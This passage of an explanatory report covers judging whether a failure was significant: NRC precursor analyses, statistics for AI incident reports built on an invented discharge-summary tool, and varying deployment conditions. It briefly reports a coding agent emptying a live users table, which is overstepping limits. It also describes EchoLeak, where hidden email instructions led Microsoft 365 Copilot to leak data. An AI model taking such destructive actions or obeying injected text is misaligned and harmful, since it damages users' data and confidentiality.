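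In the main path to core damage, the operators would have failed to restore cooling before much of the water boiled off, and then failed to add water by hand, with about nine hours before the core was exposed. The analyst estimated the probability of the first failure at 4.2 in 10,000 and of the second at a few in 100,000.

These figures come from a worksheet. To estimate the chance that the operator would fail to notice that cooling had stopped, the analyst started with a standard error rate of one in 100, divided it by 100 because there was plenty of time, doubled it for stress, and divided it by ten because a stopped pump is "obvious". The result is 2 in 100,000. But according to the licensee's timeline, the operator took several minutes to notice, because no new alarm sounded when the pump stopped. Without the reduction for obviousness, this part of the estimate would have been ten times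 higher.

If the two mistakes were independent, they would occur together about once in 100 million times. NRC guidance doesn't let analysts use a number that small. It sets a floor of one in a million on any combination of human errors, on the ground that mistakes by the same people are always linked to some degree, even if nobody can say how. The floor determined the colour of the finding, as the results (per million) show:

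| Floor on combined human error | NRC estimate | Owner's estimate | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.056 | Green |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Green |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Green |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | White |

The owner and the NRC had almost identical models. They disagreed about how to treat the people in them.

The owner argued that the plant had many ways to add water, many signs that would have alerted the operators, and 14 licensed operators on site because of the refueling work. The analyst replied that every one of those systems needed a person to start it, and that the low error rates already accounted for the warning signs. The operators had missed three signs earlier that afternoon. According to a 1983 NRC handbook, people at Three Mile Island were still misdiagnosing the accident after two hours, even though additional qualified staff had arrived. The analyst knew of no later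 guidance on how to credit extra staff.

After a public conference with the owner in November 2013, the NRC lowered the finding to Green. Sheehan (2014), an NRC spokesman, explained that the owner had shown how quickly the operators identified the problem, that steam and humidity would have given further warning, and that there were several ways to add water. The analyst had already considered much of this in September, so the final decision presumably depended on how strongly the staff believed the two mistakes were linked. Sheehan does not give a revised probability.

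A local campaign group had asked the NRC to work out how steam in the reactor building would have affected the risk. Steam might have warned the operators, but it might also have made it harder for them to reach equipment outside the control room. In its reply, the NRC (2013) enclosed the plant owner's answers to staff questions about such conditions.

### Who calculates what

The licensee describes the event and justifies its conclusions. The NRC then does its own calculation, using a risk model it has for each plant. No close equivalent of these models exists for AI systems. In 2024, licensees issued 165 LERs. Staff screened out 141, analysed the other 24 and found nine precursors (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). They added a tenth, a failed diesel generator at Waterford, which a review of LERs alone would have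 missed because the licensee had issued none for it.

ASP staff reuse the SDP rating where they can. They do their own analysis if the event was an initiating event, if several faults overlapped, or if there is no SDP rating, which can happen because the SDP covers only failings by the licensee. When an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC eventually decided that no such failing had caused it, so the SDP produced no final risk figure. The ASP calculation measures how much protection a plant lost, regardless of whether anyone was to blame, and it still gave about 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other.

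The NRC does its own calculation, but often with evidence from the licensee. At the Dresden plant in Illinois, the licensee found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. A contractor working for the licensee concluded that the system would still have worked, the licensee retracted its LER, and the ASP analyst screened the event out on that basis. For Davis-Besse, the NRC relied on the licensee's tests of the high-pressure pumps, which the NRC supervised. Licensees can also comment on draft ASP analyses. Relying on the licensee seems hard to avoid, because it has the equipment and the records. But the NRC can still change an assumption in the calculation and see whether the result changes.

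### How far to trust the numbers

Neither analysis includes a standard estimate of uncertainty. At Davis-Besse, the staff varied one major assumption at a time. The estimates in the NRC memorandum ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, a factor of 15, but all were above the threshold for a significant precursor. At Nine Mile Point, changing one assumption moved the estimate by a factor of about 17 and across the line between White and Green. The Davis-Besse category is therefore much better supported than the Nine Mile Point one, even though both estimates are very imprecise. Varying one assumption at a time can still miss the effect of several being wrong together.

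Different analysts can also reach different answers. In 1991, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that NRC staff used risk assessment inconsistently. The agency set up a working group, which wrote common guidance and recommended more training, more specialists and expert review of documents that depend on such analyses (NRC 1994). Common rules like the floor on human error make ratings more consistent, but they can't make the underlying estimate correct. At Nine Mile Point, the analyst noted that another NRC document recommends a floor ten times higher, which would presumably have put the event near the bottom of the Yellow band.

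The measures cover core damage but not harm to the public, which also depends on the containment building. Containment was intact at Davis-Besse but open for refueling at Nine Mile Point, where the analyst's preliminary estimate was that core damage would have about a one-in-two chance of causing a large release before everyone nearby could leave. A CCDP also reflects only the conditions at the time of the event. The Nine Mile Point analyst gave external events, such as earthquakes, a probability of zero because none had occurred. A licensee would therefore need to assess other conditions separately, such as the 1977 Davis-Besse event occurring at full power.

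People also disagree about how much attention low-rated events deserve. Dave Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepted that the Nine Mile Point event was relatively minor. But in *Nine Mile Point's Pyramid Scheme* (2014), he argued against a "no blood, no foul" approach, because if plants tolerate the faults in minor events, fewer other things have to go wrong in the next one. His argument is about the causes that minor and serious events share, so the ASP data don't refute it. Hunter attributes about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 to just two of them, but that total doesn't measure shared causes.

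The NRC has since moved towards putting less effort into minor issues. In March 2026, it voted for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It also revised the criteria inspectors use to screen issues. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the agency expects to document fewer findings of very low significance as a result. This will save effort on issues that mostly deserve little, but outsiders will have fewer written explanations of why the NRC considered an issue minor.

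## The evidence needed to conclude that a failure had no significant effect

Without risk models like the NRC's, an AI developer that wants to call a failure insignificant has to argue from its own records. The argument has seven steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. State in advance what size of effect counts as significant.
3. Establish how many people the failure reached and for how long.
4. Show that the investigation could have detected an effect of that size.
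5. Compare the result with an unaffected baseline.
6. Identify which safeguards worked.
7. State what remains unknown.

An invented case illustrates each step. Hospitals use an AI tool to draft discharge summaries, which are sent to a patient's family doctor and list the medicines the patient should keep taking. An update makes the tool leave some medicines out. Hospital pharmacists check the drafts and correct the errors they notice. The developer finds the fault and withdraws the update after 90 days, by which time the tool has drafted 200,000 summaries, each for a different patient. Reviewers examine a random sample of 3,000 summaries and find no dangerous omission that reached a patient. The developer must then decide whether it can report that the fault had no significant effect.

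### The harm and the size that matters

The reviewers need a definition of harm that they will all apply in the same way. They might call an omission dangerous if going without the medicine could kill the patient or put them in hospital, and count it as reaching the patient if they missed a dose before anyone corrected it. This definition excludes a patient who spent a week in pain without painkillers, so the reviewers could use it to report "no dangerous omissions" but not "no harm".

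Small choices about what to count can affect the measured result more than the failure does. Compressing a language model makes it cheaper to run, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studies claims that models perform just as well afterwards. In a side experiment on one model and one maths test, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from the same model-written text raised measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. The discharge reviewers face similar choices, such as whether a misspelled medicine counts as missing.

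The next step is to set a threshold for a significant effect. Suppose the developer and the hospitals agree that 20 affected patients, or one in 10,000, would be significant. Statistics can't determine this threshold. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say that no universal rule exists and that the choice depends on the context and the consequences of acting on the result. They therefore say researchers should state their threshold prominently and justify it. It helps to express the threshold as a number of people as well as a percentage, because an error rate of 0.1% sounds negligible but here means 200 patients.

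After an incident, choosing a threshold and outcome "in advance" can only mean choosing them before anyone has seen the outcome data. A developer that chooses later can set the threshold just above the effect it found, or report whichever outcome looks best. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found none with a numerical threshold stated beforehand.

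A developer that did not set a threshold before seeing its results still has two honest options. It can set one afterward and disclose the order of events, as *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, does. A reviewer suggested a threshold of 7 percentage points after the main results were known, and the paper labels the resulting analysis exploratory and notes that nobody had independently established that 7 points was negligible. Alternatively, the developer can choose no threshold and report the tightest bound the data support, so that readers can apply their own threshold. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) handles a similar problem this way.

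### Exposure and duration

The figure of 200,000 summaries has to come from records that show which version of the tool ran, where and when. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that incident reports give the exact model and system version, and that developers keep a log of changes for each new version.

It is safer to start counting patients from the last time someone showed that the tool worked, as with the pump tests in Licensee Event Reports. Starting from the first complaint is an easy mistake, and it would leave out about two thirds of the patients if a doctor first complained on day 60.

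Missing logs are harder to deal with. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to keep none. If the discharge tool's developer also kept logs for 30 days, it would have records for only about 67,000 of the 200,000 summaries. A clean sample from those records is evidence about the other 133,000 only if the developer can show that the fault behaved the same way throughout. In this case, the hospitals would presumably have copies of the summaries.

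*Missing data as data* uses burglaries to show how missing data can weaken a finding of zero. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and report no burglaries, burglary is at least rare there, but the same result is much weaker evidence if only 10% answer. A report should therefore give the number of records missing as well as the number searched. It should also consider why records are missing, because a crash that deletes a medicine from a summary might also delete the log entry that would have revealed the error.

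### What 3,000 clean summaries can show

If a share *p* of all summaries led to a dangerous omission reaching a patient, the chance of finding none in *n* random summaries would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if *n* random cases contain no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of operations. The rule works well when *n* is above 30.

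For 3,000 summaries, the bound is 0.1%, or 200 of the 200,000 patients. But that assumes the reviewers recognise every case they see. If they catch only 60%, the bound rises to about 0.17% (0.1% / 0.6), or about 333 patients.

The developer can estimate the catch rate by planting omissions in some summaries without telling the reviewers which ones. If the reviewers find 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 46%, which would raise the bound to about 430 patients. Planted omissions may also be easier to spot than real ones.

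The following table gives the chance that the review finds nothing, depending on how many patients the fault really affected:

| Patients affected | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers who catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 98% |
| 20 | 74% | 84% |
| 200 | 5% | 17% |
| 333 | 0.7% | 5% |

If 20 patients were affected, even a perfect review would find none of them about 74% of the time. The investigation's detection limit is therefore at least ten times the threshold of 20, so finding no affected patients can't show that the effect was below it.

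The result makes it very unlikely that 333 patients were affected, but a clean result is much weaker evidence about rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for safety tests in which researchers try to get harmful answers from a model. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates.

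By the rule of three, lowering the bound to 20 patients would take a random sample of about 30,000 summaries with perfect reviewers, or 50,000 with reviewers who catch 60%. It may take less work to focus on the patients at highest risk. Suppose 12,000 of the patients were taking insulin, blood thinners or epilepsy drugs, and the reviewers checked every one of their summaries. Even at a 60% catch rate, the chance of missing all of four affected patients is 0.4^4, or 2.6%, so finding no affected patients would rule out four or more in that group. The developer would still need evidence about everyone else. The calculation also fails if the reviewers consistently overlook one kind of omission, because they would then miss every such case.

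The bound of 333 is also not an estimate of how many patients the fault affected. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using a 95% upper bound in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. A hospital that set aside staff for 333 patients might take those staff from people who needed them more. Winkler and his co-authors prefer a Bayesian estimate that uses whatever else is known, such as omission rates from earlier audits. Starting assumptions that include no prior knowledge are less helpful because they can give different results. Assuming perfect reviewers and 3,000 clean summaries, two standard ones give average estimates of 67 and 33 patients.

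### Samples that are not random

These figures depend on the sample being random, and the most readily available evidence usually isn't. If hospitals have sent in two complaints, the developer can't calculate the rate of harm by dividing two by 200,000, because most patients and doctors may not have noticed a missing medicine or known whom to tell. Voluntary reports of drug side effects have the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

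*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) found that researchers report substantially more side effects when they actively look for them, for example with checklists, than when they wait for patients to mention them. The paper recommends asking how rigorously researchers looked and whether they excluded any patients from the analysis. Clinical trials often exclude the people most likely to suffer side effects. A developer would make a similar mistake if it reviewed only routine discharges because the complicated ones took too long.

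Even a large sample can contain few independent checks. Suppose the tool runs in 400 hospitals, and the reviewers take 75 summaries from each of 40 and find no dangerous omissions. If such omissions happen only at hospitals with a certain software setting, the reviewers have in effect checked 40 hospitals rather than 3,000 summaries. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 7.5% on the share of hospitals with the setting, so about 30 of the 400 could have it.

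### Why a non-significant test does not show that there was no effect

A developer needs to know what would have happened without the fault, because patients also go without medicines when doctors write the summaries. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, included a comparison group for the same reason. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred, but they expected some liver problems in these patients even without the painkiller.

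When the count is zero, as in the discharge review, there is no need to subtract a background rate, but a baseline can still test the review. Doctors certainly omit medicines sometimes, so if the reviewers also find no omissions in 3,000 older summaries written by doctors, they may be bad at finding them.

The developer might also compare outcomes. Suppose 13% of 2,000 patients from the fault period returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 12% of 2,000 similar patients whose summaries the tool did not draft. A standard significance test gives a *p-value* of 0.34, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time if the fault had no effect. Because researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, the developer might write that "the fault had no significant effect on readmissions", which most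 readers would take to mean that it had little or no effect.

The data don't support the conclusion that the failure had no significant effect. The 90% *confidence interval*, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a decrease of 0.7 percentage points in the readmission rate to an increase of 2.7. Across 200,000 patients, an increase of 2.7 points would mean about 5,400 extra readmissions. The test was non-significant because the groups were small.

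Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that was too small to support its conclusion. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled only 100. That gave them a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also discuss 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors took a long time to recognize this because the individual results were misleading.

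### Equivalence testing

To show that an effect is small, an investigator has to reverse the ordinary test, which assumes no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. An *equivalence test* assumes that the effect is large enough to matter, and the investigator can call it negligible only if the data contradict this. The usual method is *two one-sided tests* (TOST). With a threshold of *m*, one test checks whether the data rule out an increase of *m* or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a decrease of *m* or more. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the investigator can conclude that the effect lies within the threshold. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*.

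Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, gives an invented example about the heart rates of red deer, in which differences below 10 beats per minute don't matter. In both versions, the ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.245, so someone who looked only at that test would report "no difference" both times. In the first version, both one-sided tests are significant, so the difference is too small to matter. In the second, one of the one-sided tests has a p-value of 0.437, so the researcher needs more data.

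Suppose the discharge tool's developer obtains readmission data for all 200,000 patients and 200,000 comparison patients, and the rates are 12.1% and 12.0%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.07 to +0.27 points. If the developer had set a threshold of 0.5 points in advance, the result would count as no significant effect. But a 0.5-point increase is 1,000 extra readmissions, and the upper end of the interval is about 540. Twenty extra readmissions would change the rate by only 0.01 points, which this comparison could not detect. Population-wide outcome data can help rule out widespread harm, but they are poor evidence against rare harm, however many patients they cover.

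For a safety-impact claim, only an increase in harm matters, so the developer needs only one of the two tests. The other is still a useful check, because if patients seem to do much better when the tool omits their medicines, the two groups probably differ in some other way, such as age or season, and the comparison isn't reliable.

Timing can also distort the comparison. If the developer collects the data a week after withdrawing the update, many recent patients won't yet have had 30 days to return to hospital. Someone who stops taking a blood thinner might have a stroke months later. Counting dangerous omissions avoids some of this delay, because a reviewer can identify an omission without waiting for an injury. The developer can also repeat the outcome comparison after six months and say in the first report that it will do so.

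The developer can also get a baseline by running the faulty and corrected versions of the tool on the same patient records. This shows which summaries changed, but the developer must report both those that got better and those that got worse. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions, but only the first was right on 8.5% of the questions and only the second on another 9.1%. An average would similarly hide the harm from an update that hurt some patients and helped others.

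The amount of disagreement also determines how many records the developer needs. Under Singh's formula, if the two versions disagree on a share *d* of cases and the threshold is *m*, an equivalence test needs about

*n* = (2.49 × √*d* / *m*)²

cases to have an 80% chance of passing when there is truly no average difference. For the maths test, with *d* at 17.66% and *m* at 2 points, that is about 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as the test had.

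### Safeguards and remaining unknowns

If no dangerous omission reached a patient in the sample, the developer should report whether the tool made none in those drafts or pharmacists corrected them. It can find out by comparing each draft with the final summary. It should also report how many the pharmacists corrected, because that number matters to any hospital where pharmacists don't check the drafts.

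A hospital policy that requires pharmacists to check drafts does not show that they did, just as a backup pump can be installed but unavailable. The report also should not credit a safeguard when harm was avoided by luck, such as when a patient had spare tablets at home.

The report should then list what the developer still doesn't know, as specifically as possible. "We could not trace 4,100 patients who had moved" is much more useful than "some uncertainty remains". Harm that nobody thought to look for is the hardest to describe. The reviewers were looking for missing medicines, and might not have noticed if the update had also changed some doses.

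Testers can sometimes calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure they haven't yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for doing this, which lets them stop testing once the bound is low enough. In its simplest form, the method assumes that test inputs are independent random draws from the same distribution. It can only count failures that the testers recognise, so it would help with wrong doses only if the reviewers checked doses.

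### Presenting the conclusion as an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that sets out a claim and the evidence for it, so that someone else can check each part. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that AI companies write one before releasing their most capable systems, with verifiable evidence for every claim. The same form works after a failure, and it can be short:

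| Part | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, dangerous omissions reached no more than about 333 of 200,000 patients. |
| Argument | A random sample contained no cases. If more than 333 patients had gone without an important medicine, reviewers who catch 60% of cases would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. |
| Evidence | Version records for all 90 days, the method of drawing the sample, the findings for all 3,000 summaries, and the results of the test with planted omissions. |
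| Facts that would defeat it | The update ran in hospitals missing from the records. Reviewers catch far fewer than 60% of real omissions. The omissions cluster in hospitals that the sample largely missed. |

This claim is weaker than "no significant effect", because the agreed threshold was 20 patients. Writing out the case makes the gap easy to see. The last row is useful to outsiders, since a hospital that knows the update ran on its wards can check whether it appears in the developer's records.

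An assurance case can still mislead if the developer leaves out unfavourable evidence. Suppose 200 patients were affected, and perfect reviewers examined 3,000 random summaries. They would have about a 5% chance of finding nothing. If the developer commissioned five such reviews, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one found nothing, and the developer could publish only that one. Nobody could detect the omission from the published review, which might have no flaws of its own.

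The report should therefore list every search the developer carried out, including those it abandoned. It should also give outsiders a way to check the individual results. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with the question-by-question results needed to check it. The developer of a hospital tool can't publish patient records, but it could let an independent auditor examine them.

### Wording for each strength of conclusion

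The wording should match what the developer has established:

| What the developer has established | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The failure reached nobody | "The faulty version never ran outside our test system. Our deployment records for the period are complete." |
| The effect was below the threshold | "Before the review, we set a threshold of 20 patients. With 95% confidence, dangerous omissions reached fewer than 20." |
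| The effect has an upper bound, but it is above the threshold | "We found no cases in 3,000 random summaries. The fault could still have affected up to about 333 patients (95% confidence), so we cannot call its effect insignificant." |
| A search found nothing, but its detection limit is unknown | "We searched all complaints and found no cases. We do not know what share of cases this search would find." |
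| Nobody has looked | "We have not investigated whether the fault harmed any patient." |

None of these sentences uses the word "significant" by itself, because a statistician may take it to mean that a p-value was below 0.05, while a patient will take it to mean that the harm was serious.

### Urgent reports

One objection is that gathering this evidence would delay reports that people need quickly. If a tool is leaving medicines out of discharge summaries, hospitals need to know today, before anyone has finished reviewing 3,000 records.

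The first notice of an incident should be separate from the final report. Ortega proposes that AI companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, briefly describing what happened, its effects and the company's response. The company would investigate the causes later. Other industries already work this way. Laboratories that work with modified organisms must tell the United States National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment. Nuclear plants notify the NRC within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, but have 60 days to submit a Licensee Event Report.

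A first notice doesn't need a conclusion about the effect. The discharge tool's developer could write: "Since March 1, an update has left medicines out of some discharge summaries. Up to 200,000 patients may have an incomplete summary. We do not yet know whether anyone has come to harm." A hospital can act on that immediately. The risk is that a developer under pressure will write "no known harm" instead and nobody will correct it. A first notice should therefore describe the effect as unknown if it is, and give a date for the next update.

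The time a full investigation takes is a more serious concern. At ten minutes per summary, 3,000 summaries take 500 hours, which ten reviewers could finish in under two weeks. Reviewing 50,000 would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. A small company may reasonably decide not to investigate every fault this fully. It can then use one of the weaker statements in the table, which take much less work to support.

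## Assessing the same failure under other deployment conditions

Even a well-supported statement about the discharge-summary tool applies only to the hospitals that used it and how they worked during those 90 days. A hospital considering buying the tool needs to know what the same fault would do on its own wards.

Suppose the developer compares the tool's drafts with the final versions of the 3,000 sampled summaries and finds six dangerous omissions in the drafts, all of which pharmacists had corrected. That is 1 in 500, or about 400 across all 200,000 summaries. A separate test shows that pharmacists catch 95% of such omissions, so about 20 reached patients.

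During the incident, a pharmacist checked every draft. But suppose the hospitals plan to end weekend pharmacy cover, and 15% of summaries date from weekends. Then 60 of the 400 omissions would reach patients unchecked, and pharmacists would miss 5% of the other 340, or 17. The same fault would therefore lead to about 77 omissions reaching patients, nearly four times as many as during the incident.

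The figure of 77 is rough because it is based on only six omissions. The true omission rate could plausibly be as low as a third of the estimate or as high as twice the estimate. The ratio between the two totals is firmer, because the omission rate affects both equally, but it depends on what share of omissions the pharmacists catch. If they caught 99%, only 4 omissions would have reached patients in the incident, but about 63 would do so without weekend cover, 16 times as many. The better a safeguard works, the less a reader can infer from the harm in one incident about the harm to expect in a place without that safeguard.

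### A procedure in five steps

1. List the conditions that held during the incident.
2. Vary those that could have changed the outcome.
3. Keep the variations that are credible.
4. Reassess the consequences under each one.
5. Report the most serious credible case, with its assumptions.

The list made in the first step needs to include the conditions that limited the harm as well as the causes of the failure. Investigators can easily miss these conditions because they tend to list what went wrong. Full pharmacy cover, for example, explains why about 380 of the 400 omissions did no harm, although it played no part in the tool leaving medicines out.

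European Union law requires aviation authorities to do part of this assessment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires them to classify an occurrence by its risk rather than its actual outcome. An assessor names the "worst likely accident outcome", then identifies which barrier stopped the event and which barriers remained between the event and that accident. The assessor does not count barriers that come before the one that stopped the event, and marks each remaining or failed barrier as known or assumed.

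Suppose two airliners come too close, with more than 100 lives at risk, and a collision warning prompts the pilots to turn away. The scheme gives the warning a weight of 3. If the pilots could still have swerved at the last moment, that adds 1, and the total of 4 puts the event in the red, high-risk band. Another barrier, also worth 1, covers protections that include "providence". If an assessor assumes that this barrier remained as well, the total rises to 5, the event drops to the yellow band, and its numerical risk value falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Readers can tell from the word "assumed" that the rating depends on a guess.

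AI developers could label safeguards in the same way. For example, a pharmacist's check is known to have worked if the logs show the pharmacist adding a missing medicine, while a family doctor who might have noticed the omission is only an assumed safeguard.

The aviation score has a narrower purpose than the five steps, because it measures how close one event came to an accident. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) says a similar method rates the risk of a single event, not of all similar events. AI developers need the wider assessment too, because one version of a model can run for thousands of customers with different safeguards.

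For the fourth step, AI developers have an advantage over nuclear plant operators because they can often repeat the failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping what investigators need to reconstruct an incident, including the model version, runtime environment and settings. With those, a developer can change one condition, such as an agent's permissions, and run the system again on a test machine. Outputs vary from run to run, so one harmless repeat shows little. Reruns also can't show how a tired pharmacist would respond to the output.

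### Conditions to vary in an AI incident

| Condition | What the investigator asks | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | What else could the system have read, changed or deleted? | Tools and their versions, permissions, credentials, and the state of each tool before and after |
| Autonomy | What if nobody had to approve the action? | Approval settings and a log of actions and approvals |
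| Human review | What if the reviewer was absent or rushed? | Staff rotas, time spent per review, drafts and corrected versions |
| Direct or third-party access | Does the failure also occur in other companies' products? | Customers using the version, with their instructions and filters |
| Domain | What would the same error do in medicine or finance? | Documents on intended use and a sample of requests by sector |
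| Language | Is the failure more common or harder to spot in another language? | Language of each request and test results by language |
| Scale | What if many more people had used the system? | Usage by version and plans for wider release |
| Time to detection | How long could the fault have gone unnoticed? | Times of release, first failure, first alert and correction, and how someone found the fault |
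| Deliberate misuse | Could someone trigger the failure on purpose? | Full inputs, including emails and web pages, and reports of abuse |
| Failure of another safeguard | What if one more safeguard had failed at the same time? | Logs, test dates and outages for each safeguard, and any parts they share |

An agent's permissions can affect the amount of damage more than the error itself does. The coding agent that emptied a live table of users in July 2026 could have done much more damage if its credentials had also given it access to the backups. Developers may not know what access a user granted, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests asking users to volunteer such details, as many software packages already do.

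Third parties may use a model without a safeguard that the developer assumes is present. A chatbot on the developer's website usually runs with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for how the model should behave. Programmers who connect to the same model directly may get no such prompt. If the developer fixed a fault by adding a line to the prompt, the fault may remain in other companies' products that use the model.

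*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that models sometimes succeed at a task in English but fail at it in another language, so developers should check other languages separately. A developer that tested only English conversations should say so.

The records on human review must show what the reviewer's role was. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) lists several roles for people who work alongside an AI system, including correcting its errors and being accountable for them, and warns that vagueness about the role hides risks. A doctor who signs a summary to take legal responsibility may never compare it with the patient's notes, so counting that signature as a second check would overstate the protection.

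Detection time multiplies the effect of the other conditions. At about 2,200 discharge summaries a day and without weekend pharmacists, the fault would have affected about 77 patients in 90 days and about 154 in 180 days. Whether 180 days is credible depends on how the developer found the fault. An automatic alarm would probably go off just as early next time. If the developer found out only because a pharmacist happened to mention the problem to a friend at the company, detection could plausibly take much longer.

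The accidental failure rate is not a useful guide to deliberate misuse. A fault that affects one request in a million by chance can affect every request from someone who knows how to trigger it. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, allowed an attacker to extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, and the recipient didn't have to do anything. Researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. To assess what an attacker could have done, an investigator would need to know which files and mailboxes the assistant could reach, as well as what the researchers extracted.

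Even without an attacker, failure rates may not carry over from one deployment to another. Khlaaf explains that hardware components fail at random, at measurable rates, whereas software fails systematically in particular circumstances. Suppose the discharge tool drops a medicine only when a doctor has typed its name instead of choosing it from a menu. The rate of 1 in 500 then depends on how often doctors in those hospitals type names. In a hospital where they do so ten times as often, about 1 summary in 50 might have a dangerous omission. To estimate this, an investigator needs to know the cause of the failure as well as its average rate.

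### Deciding which conditions are credible

The simplest test is whether the condition already exists somewhere. If three of the 400 hospitals using the tool have no pharmacist at weekends, unchecked summaries are a realistic condition. Usage logs, staff rotas and customer contracts can settle many cases like this, but they describe past use, and a newly released system has little of it.

Investigators can also look at what the developer says the system is for. If the developer offers the tool on its website to small clinics with no pharmacist, it can't dismiss use without a pharmacist's review as far-fetched. Release plans are also relevant, because a condition that will hold next month is clearly credible.

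Some customers will ignore the instructions. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when they manage risk. The Act defines this as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The same test works when assessing an incident. Busy staff who approve drafts unread are misusing the discharge tool, but a developer could easily have predicted it. The unchecked case therefore remains credible even if the manual tells pharmacists to check every draft.

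Makers of automated vehicles set limits more formally by defining an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work, such as certain types of road, weather and times of day. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes this from the operational domain, which covers all the surroundings in which vehicles travel. A system might be designed only for motorways in clear weather, while the operational domain also includes city streets and snow.

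Every condition inside the design domain is credible, because the manufacturer has said that the system will work there. A condition outside it may also be credible. For example, fog can form while a car is already on the motorway, so an investigator has to ask what would stop the car from continuing. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much to watch the road. Both ideas apply to AI models, which often cause harm while running as built.

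Khlaaf proposes design domains for AI systems in general. Each would describe the field of use, the people involved, the ways into the system, the assets at risk, and user characteristics, such as age or disability, that can change the consequences. A model that companies use in many fields would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, general-purpose models have too many applications for anyone to assess their risks. If a developer has never defined a design domain for its chatbot, an investigator could start with the chatbot's most common observed uses and add any rarer use in which an error could seriously injure someone.

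These tests would exclude some cases, such as one in which no pharmacist in any of the 400 hospitals checked a summary for 90 days. All 400 omissions would then reach patients, but the records contain no evidence that this could happen. It is credible that one hospital would operate without checks. Its patients would face 2 dangerous omissions per 1,000 summaries, compared with 0.1 during the incident. The higher rate is more useful to that hospital than any national total.

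### What repeated incidents can show

An investigator without access to other customers' logs can look for the same failure in public records. The AI Incident Database has a category for repeats, called *variants*. McGregor and colleagues proposed it in 2022 because some AI systems fail in the same way thousands of times, and editors can't process each event separately. They define a variant as an event that involves the same system as a known incident, has the same causes and produces similar harms. Each variant gets its own number, which is placed after the original incident's number. The category was also meant to help build large sets of examples.

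The definition is now slightly looser. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask for the same system and "substantially similar" causes and harms. If nobody knows which system was involved, or the mechanism was quite different, editors should usually call the event a related incident instead.

A variant is strong evidence that a condition is credible, because the failure has already happened under that condition. But variants are unlikely to include the most serious case, because their harms must be similar. An event in which a fault killed someone would not normally count as a variant of one in which the same fault wasted a user's time. Investigators should therefore also search related incidents and other entries for the same system.

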